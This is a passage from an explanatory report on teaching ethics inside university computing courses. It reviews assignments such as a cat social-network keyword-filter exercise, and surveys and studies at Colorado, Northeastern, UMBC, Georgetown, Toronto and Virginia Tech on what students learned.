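Three instructors, two teaching assistants and the guest speakers helped write the paper, so they were assessing their own work. They thought many students already knew that ethics mattered in technology and needed only a small push to connect it with writing code. Their less flattering observations are more persuasive, because they had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

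Students who struggled with the programming paid less attention to the ethics. Engagement seemed lowest in the full-size information science classes, where many students came from non-technical majors. These students also wrote less inventive ads, possibly because they were worried about getting the code right. This is a serious problem for embedding ethics in introductory courses, because the students who most need the ethics lessons may have little attention left for them.

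Grading made the problem worse because large courses often use software that checks whether a program gives the right output but can't assess what a student thinks about fairness. The two replacement assignments therefore left the ethics ungraded, as does BYU's version, in which an automatic grader compares the student's files with an answer key. A student could get full marks without considering why an applicant might have an interest score of zero.

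The team proposed starting with assignments that students usually find easy and making sure the new setting did not make them harder. For harder topics, instructors could hold the discussion before the coding. Students could also review their solutions together, giving them another chance to discuss their choices. Fiesler's Black Mirror Writers' Room, an exercise described in *Assignments that Blend Ethics and Technology* (2020), might suit an early discussion. In it, small groups use science fiction to think about a technology's unintended consequences.

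For grading, the team suggested short written answers (possibly marked pass/fail), having students assess one another, or a brief interview with each student. Ten-minute interviews in a class of 700 would take almost 120 hours, so a course would need many teaching assistants. The team also recommended training all assistants in the ethics material, or giving one of them special responsibility for it. Guest speakers had done much of this work in the pilot, and the team did not think this would last.

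Students in later courses also connected effort with grades. For *It's Not Exactly Meant to Be Realistic*, Tran and Fiesler (2024) held 11 focus groups with 29 Colorado students working on team computing projects. Ethics played a very small part in the projects. Students often said that a class project had no real users, so nobody could get hurt. One wanted the rubric to award points for considering a project's impact, because students would not do it unless asked. Others preferred extra credit. About two-thirds of the participants were graduate students, many of whom had studied elsewhere as undergraduates, so their answers don't show how well Colorado's introductory assignments worked.

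### Sixteen students and a social network for cats

In its 2021 paper, the team promised a formal evaluation of technical and ethical learning. Its 2023 study of student perspectives, *This Applies to the Real World*, instead sought detailed criticism of a new assignment. Jarzemsky, Paup and Fiesler (2023) recruited 16 students who had already taken introductory programming and met them in five 90-minute focus groups. They advertised the study only as an evaluation of computer science teaching, to avoid attracting people with a particular interest in ethics.

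The assignment is about Catter, a fictional social media platform for cats where posts about dogs are unwanted. Students first write a filter that removes any post containing "dog". The dogs get around it with words such as "doggos" and "dawg", so students add a longer list of banned words. They then use an existing language tool to remove negative posts about cats. The assignment ends with a written reflection and a video on how simple keyword filters miss sexist and racist speech.

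Participants quickly connected Catter with real platforms. They talked about censorship, echo chambers and the power of a few executives to decide what stays up. One began to question the ready-made tools that other courses had told students to use. But few considered harmful posts that a filter might miss until they reached the reflection. Jarzemsky and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the cats in the scenario were banning harmless posts, and concluded that the reflection was worth keeping. The 2019–20 assignments had no written reflection and relied on discussion to raise issues that the code did not, so students may have missed similar problems.

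All but two participants thought that the video and reflection belonged in a computer science class. One student said they would be unhappy to write a paper in a course they had chosen for its technical content, and others said they would see the reflection as a way to bump up their grade. A few worried that instructors would push their own values or that students would go along with the majority. Jarzemsky and colleagues suggested asking open-ended questions and replacing written answers with class discussion. Discussion would address the complaint about writing but could increase the pressure to conform.

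The participants read the assignment and planned a solution, but they did not have to finish the code for a grade, and five of the 16 were graduate students. The study therefore could not show whether beginners would still think about censorship while struggling with the programming, which was the main difficulty in the pilot. Jarzemsky and colleagues also acknowledged that participants may have tended to give favorable answers. The groups were more useful for producing ideas, including an assignment in which students match organ donors with patients using different sorting rules and compare who benefits.

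### Student fellows and reluctant instructors

Fiesler also tried to bring ethics into courses through the students taking them. For spring 2020, CU Boulder offered $500 fellowships to undergraduates enrolled in a technical computing course in any department. The fellows met for an hour a week to discuss current events and ethical issues related to their courses. They also helped find ways to add ethics to introductory programming. Fiesler told Tan that the fellows might raise these issues in their own classes. There appears to be no published evaluation of whether they did. The program chose students partly for their interest in the subject, so some might have raised the issues without it.

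Colorado later had a similar program, the Just Computing Fellows, run by Evan Peck. According to Lindquist, in *Opportunity for undergrads*, it offered faculty summer pay to work the results of student projects into their courses. The pay gave instructors a reason to act on the students' work without relying on students to approach them first.

In *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses*, Smith, Payne and colleagues (2022) surveyed 138 people who taught computing in higher education, over 90% of them in the United States. Of the respondents, 93% agreed that students gained value from discussing ethics in computing classes, but 51% also agreed that some computing topics have no ethical component. Greer and Wolf's much smaller survey had found a similar gap between supporting ethics in general and seeing a place for it in particular courses.

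Of the 42 instructors who said they left ethics out of the course they described, 60% reported no specific barrier. Their reasons included a crowded syllabus, lack of control over the curriculum and a belief that ethics belonged in another course. One algorithms instructor cared about ethics but could not think of an issue that fit the class. Ready-made materials, like the voter roll assignment from Utah, Haverford and Brown, could help that instructor. They would be less helpful to the 23% of all respondents who thought students needed basic computing skills before they could think about ethical issues. Colorado's experience with struggling beginners somewhat supports that view, but it could equally be a reason to use easier assignments.

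Smith and colleagues found that instructors who had a professional community to discuss ethics with were more likely to teach it. They recommended building such communities, but teaching ethics could instead lead people to these communities, because those who teach it may seek out others who do. The recruitment message mentioned ethics, so instructors with no interest in it were probably less likely to answer, and the true level of support is likely lower than 93%.

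### A measure of what ethics courses do

In August 2025, Fiesler launched an online AI ethics syllabus built from short videos. A study that came out the same month may be more useful for judging projects like Colorado's. In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) tested a questionnaire on two groups of computing students and professionals in the United States, with 474 and 464 usable responses. The questionnaire covers attitudes such as how much people value ethics training and how confident they are about raising ethical concerns at work.

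In the second group, people who had completed a computing ethics or professionalism course were more confident in their ability to deal with ethical issues and in employers' willingness to respond. They were also more likely to hold what Padiyath and colleagues call techno-solutionist beliefs, for instance that the right techniques can always correct a biased dataset. Taking a course had no statistically significant link with valuing marginalized people's perspectives. All of these results are self-reported, and people who chose an ethics course may already have differed from those who did not. The survey asked only about dedicated courses, so its results do not apply directly to embedded assignments.

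The finding about techno-solutionism still matters for the admissions assignment, in which students discover that a score is unfair and fix it with more code. Without a good discussion, they could come away thinking that a few extra rules are enough to fix an unfair algorithm. An instructor could test this by giving the questionnaire before and after the assignment, and to a similar class that does the old version.

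## What studies at Northeastern, UMBC and Georgetown found

Northeastern University asked its students the same questions before and after its ethics modules, but it had no similar comparison class without the modules. At the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), researchers compared two versions of an introductory course and interviewed students again eight months later. Georgetown's Ethics Lab surveyed one class on its first day. In all three cases, people involved in the teaching also assessed it.

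### How values analysis in design works

Northeastern teaches students a method called values analysis in design. Students learn to identify who a technology affects, which values conflict and how design choices settle the conflict. The method covers the philosophical part of a broader approach called Value Sensitive Design, in which designers also study how people use a technology and what is technically possible.

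*Value Analysis Design* (Ricks, 2023) has students ask, in order, who the stakeholders are, what values are at stake for them, where one value has to give way to another, and which ethical lines the design must not cross. Students repeat the process as they learn more. In a robotics course, they apply it to a "carebot", a robot that helps look after sick or elderly people. A carebot never gets tired, but it collects sensitive information and may replace human company.

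The method is meant to correct beliefs that the Northeastern team often met in class. In *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, Kopec, Magnani and colleagues describe students who think technology is a neutral tool and any harm is the user's responsibility. Others accept that design raises moral questions but leave them to a compliance department, or assume that anything legal is acceptable. Some expect every ethical problem to have a technical solution. A programmer who holds any of these beliefs has little reason to think hard about ethics while designing something.

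The module in Northeastern's introductory AI course took two 100-minute sessions. In the first, small groups worked through dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an MIT website about whom a self-driving car should save. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill two jaywalkers or swerve and kill one person crossing legally. Students listed the factors that mattered to them, then discussed whether a survey of public opinion is a good guide to how cars should behave. After a short lecture on stakeholders, the class proposed technical changes or policies to reduce conflicts between them and criticized each proposal.

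In the second session, on bias, groups examined systems such as facial recognition, worked out where bias could have entered and predicted who might be harmed. Lectures took only about 45 of the 200 minutes. For homework, each student spent about an hour analyzing an AI application, including the worst that could happen if it were widely used. Teaching assistants graded this as part of the regular problem set, so the ethics work counted toward the grade, which it did not in Colorado's two replacement assignments.

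### Northeastern's before-and-after survey

In fall 2021, philosophers Meica Magnani and Vance Ricks taught modules in seven sections of five courses on AI, language processing, web development, cybersecurity and machine learning. The sections had 462 enrollments at the start but 416 different students, because some took more than one course. The team pre-registered the study by publishing its hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to choose whichever analysis gives the best result.

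Before the modules, 329 students answered the survey, and 335 answered it afterwards. The team excluded students who rushed, attended no sessions or did not submit exactly one matching pair of surveys. That left 189 students, about 45% of the total. They rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, paraphrased | Average before | Average after | Already at the best possible answer |
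|---|---|---|---|
| Technology design is "value laden" at multiple points | 3.87 | 4.21 | 25% |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | 64% |
| Any design choice the law permits is morally permissible (the team hoped for disagreement) | 1.80 | 1.61 | 50% |
| Designers need to work with experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 | 61% |
| Check question: before enrolling, I was sure I wanted to major in computing | 3.63 | 3.71 | Not applicable |

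The changes on the first three statements were statistically significant. The check question was about the past, so its average should have stayed the same, but it rose by 0.08, as much as the average for considering moral implications. When the team compared the other changes with this rise, only those on "value laden" design and the law remained significant.

These effects are small. A rise of 0.34 is equivalent to about a third of the students moving up one step and nobody else changing. The "value laden" result may partly reflect vocabulary, since a student who didn't know the term could have chosen the middle answer at first and agreed after learning it. The statement about the law uses ordinary language, so its smaller change is more convincing evidence that students changed their minds.

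Many students already gave the answer the team wanted, which left little room for improvement. Basl and colleagues say Northeastern students take an introductory course on the ethics of technology before the modules, which may help explain the high starting scores. Responses to the statement about other disciplines, which comes closest to testing the belief in purely technical solutions, did not change significantly. That matters because Padiyath and colleagues found this kind of belief to be more common among people who had taken an ethics course.

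After the modules, students also rated what they had gained, with averages of 4.13 for noticing ethical implications, 4.23 for appreciating the range of concerns, 4.03 for motivation to address them at work and 3.88 for being able to find help. The statement that the module had improved their programming averaged only 2.58. Kopec and colleagues took this as a sign that students were not simply trying to please them. The low score does suggest that students weren't agreeing with everything, but anyone who wanted to please an ethics instructor could easily have guessed which answers to give.

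The team also used its results to question Harvard's advice that computer science instructors must be closely involved and that programs need substantial funding. Some of Northeastern's modules had little input from the course instructor, and the university has no philosophy doctoral program to supply teaching assistants. The study shows that students can respond favorably to a cheaper program. The team did not compare modules with more and less instructor involvement, so Harvard's approach could still work better.

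Magnani and Ricks hold the two permanent posts that came out of Northeastern's pilot. According to Basl and colleagues, the philosophy department and the engineering college have since jointly hired another philosopher to do similar work in the engineering college. In 2023 Ricks listed among the method's weaknesses that outcomes were hard to assess and that students might not remember it after a couple of sessions.

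### What UMBC students remembered

UMBC's study followed students for longer. In December 2019, UMBC said it would compare ethics awareness between students in its original introductory computing course and students in a new version built around team discussions. It also planned to ask students a year later how they had used ethics in other computing classes.

In the published study, *Responsible Computing*, McDonald, Akinsiku and colleagues (2022) made a different comparison. The first-year students all covered the same basic material on data collection, tracking, bias and privacy, but one group also had peer-led discussions throughout the course. This design can help show what the discussions added, but not whether students who studied ethics did better than students who didn't.

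The researchers observed the course, examined students' projects and interviewed students during the course and eight months later. Students recognized that technology can put people at risk because of their race, gender and, to some extent, age. They had more trouble saying who was responsible for those risks, what to do about biased designs and how to protect the people they thought were vulnerable.

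Northeastern's survey could easily miss this problem, because a student can strongly agree that designers should consider moral implications without knowing who should fix a biased hiring program. Interviews are slower, but the interviewer can ask what the student would do next.

McDonald and colleagues saw value in formal peer-led discussion but found that any chance for group discussion helped students think about social justice. So an instructor who cannot train peer leaders could reasonably start with ordinary group work.

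Eight months later, students tended to recall and apply ethical issues that were closely related to their own identities. McDonald and colleagues concluded that empathy has limits. Students may also have cared about those issues before the course, which would make them easier to remember. Either way, a programmer who thinks mainly of people like themselves will overlook many of the people a product affects. Role plays like Georgia Tech's, in which students have to speak for someone else, might help, but researchers would need to check what students remembered months afterwards.

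### Georgetown's first-day answers

Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Uncovering Ethical Concerns in Programming* reports a survey from the first day of Ray Essick's Advanced Programming class. 85% of students agreed that computer scientists have a duty to consider the social impact of their work, but 48% agreed that they had done their job if their program worked and was maintainable. If the same students answered both questions, at least 33% must have agreed with both statements. Those students may have thought of social impact as a duty separate from the job.

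These baseline figures record what students believed before the teaching started, so they cannot show whether Georgetown's exercises worked. To find out, the lab would need to ask the same questions at the end of the semester, preferably also in a similar class without the exercises. The statement about a working program would be the better one to repeat, because agreement with it could fall a long way, while agreement with the statement about social impact was already close to its maximum.

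The lab did use the answers to judge what students needed. Its first session was a revised version of an earlier exercise that had asked whether computer science is value neutral. The new version assumed that it is not, and students looked for ethical problems at different stages of software development. In a case about reusing old software in a new medical device, they asked whether anyone had tested it on a wide range of patients. One group discussing a Tesla touch screen worried that a police officer might mistake it for a mounted laptop and pull the driver over.

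These are thoughtful answers, but the lab chose which ones to publish. The new exercise also gives students less reason to argue about neutrality. The first belief Northeastern tries to correct is that technology is just a tool, but a student who believes this could complete the exercise without changing their mind.

### Tests with a comparison group

None of these three studies shows how similar students would have answered without ethics teaching. Research at the University of Toronto, which was not a Challenge winner, has come closer. Diane Horton and colleagues, whose abstracts are on the university's *Publications and Presentations* page, tested two modules on COVID-19 contact tracing in a second programming course in 2021. In the modules, students argued for the interests of assigned stakeholders, such as health professionals or people who put privacy first. Students in a different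 programming course received no modules.

Somerset's *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'* lists 217 students in the group with modules and 624 in the group without. Students in both groups answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them, for a total score out of 42.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With modules | 28.14 | 32.39 | +4.25 |
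| Without modules | 27.87 | 28.21 | +0.34 |

The two changes differ by 3.9 points, or about two-thirds of a point per question. The scores of students without modules barely changed, which suggests that answering the survey twice has little effect by itself. That makes Northeastern's results somewhat more believable, although Northeastern surveyed different students and asked different questions.

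Toronto did not assign students to the groups at random. The group without modules had more women (38% compared with 24%) and more students who were the first in their family to attend college or university (15% compared with 6%). The groups' similar starting scores make these differences less worrying, but the two courses could have affected students differently in other ways.

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2023 follow-up on repeated modules. Scores fell between semesters, then returned to their earlier level when students took another module. Taking several modules in the same semester did not raise confidence any further. These results support spreading modules over several years. They also suggest that Northeastern may have measured the effect near its peak, because it closed its final survey within two weeks of the last session. More practice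 could still improve students' reasoning, which Toronto's scale did not test.

Virginia Tech's more recent results are in the same direction, but the study had no comparison group. In *Embedded Ethics in CS*, Farghally, Seyam and Ellis (2025) surveyed students before and after ethics assignments in three courses in spring 2024. They collected 444 paired responses from a second-year course, 121 from a third-year course and 38 from a final-year project course. In one third-year assignment, students learned to calculate an algorithm's carbon footprint and wrote about what its designers owe the environment.

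Students' confidence rose on most questions in the two larger courses, but in the project course it improved significantly on only one of six. Farghally and colleagues suggest this is because the class was small, which made changes harder to detect, and because its students had already taken a required standalone ethics course. Half of the students in each of the larger courses wanted similar assignments in other courses, almost the same share as in Colorado's survey.

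Studies at Northeastern, Toronto and Virginia Tech generally found that short modules or assignments can improve what students say about ethics and their ability to deal with it. Their questions differ too much to compare the sizes of the effects. There is less evidence that students apply these lessons in later classes. *Responsible Computing* includes some from UMBC's interviews, but *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) reports no known test of whether ethics teaching in theory courses improves students' ethical reasoning in later technical ones.

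### From confidence to conduct

Most of these surveys measure attitudes or confidence, which matter more if they affect what people do. Padiyath and colleagues looked for a link between confidence and action among 132 people who had noticed an ethical problem at work. Those who had acted, for instance by raising the problem with colleagues or refusing to work on a project, tended to be more confident in their ability and in their employer's willingness to respond. The relationship was modest, and it could exist because successfully raising a concern makes people more confident.

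Toronto has also asked students about their work placements. One said they had added accessibility features that nobody had asked for, and another said the modules had helped them handle personal data more carefully. Horton said in a University of Toronto article about a teaching award that the team had evidence that students were better able to identify ethical issues in their work. The 2024 paper's abstract is worded more cautiously and includes a call for further assessment. Students' reports can help explain how a module might help, but they are not observations of what students did. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative* page describes a continuing study that compares students who have had modules with students who have not, including during placements.

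Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about how they decide where to apply for jobs. Respondents ranked pay highest among the six listed considerations, with an average position of 2.31, and ethical concerns lowest, at 5.01. Some had applied to companies connected with practices that concerned them. When the researchers gave them examples of those practices, only 55% said they were now less likely to apply.

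Nearly all of the respondents whose degree requirements the researchers checked attended universities that required some ethics teaching, either as a standalone course or in modules. This doesn't show that the teaching failed, because there was no comparison group of students without it, who might have ranked ethics even lower. Many respondents also said they badly needed a job. But the survey does show why high motivation scores, like those at Northeastern, are a poor guide to what students will do when acting on their values could mean giving something up.

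The teaching may also have given students little practice in deciding whether to take a job. Abdalla and colleagues looked at ethics syllabi from the six institutions with the most respondents and found only one that explicitly treated students as future workers with moral responsibilities of their own. Most of the others covered professional standards and past scandals.
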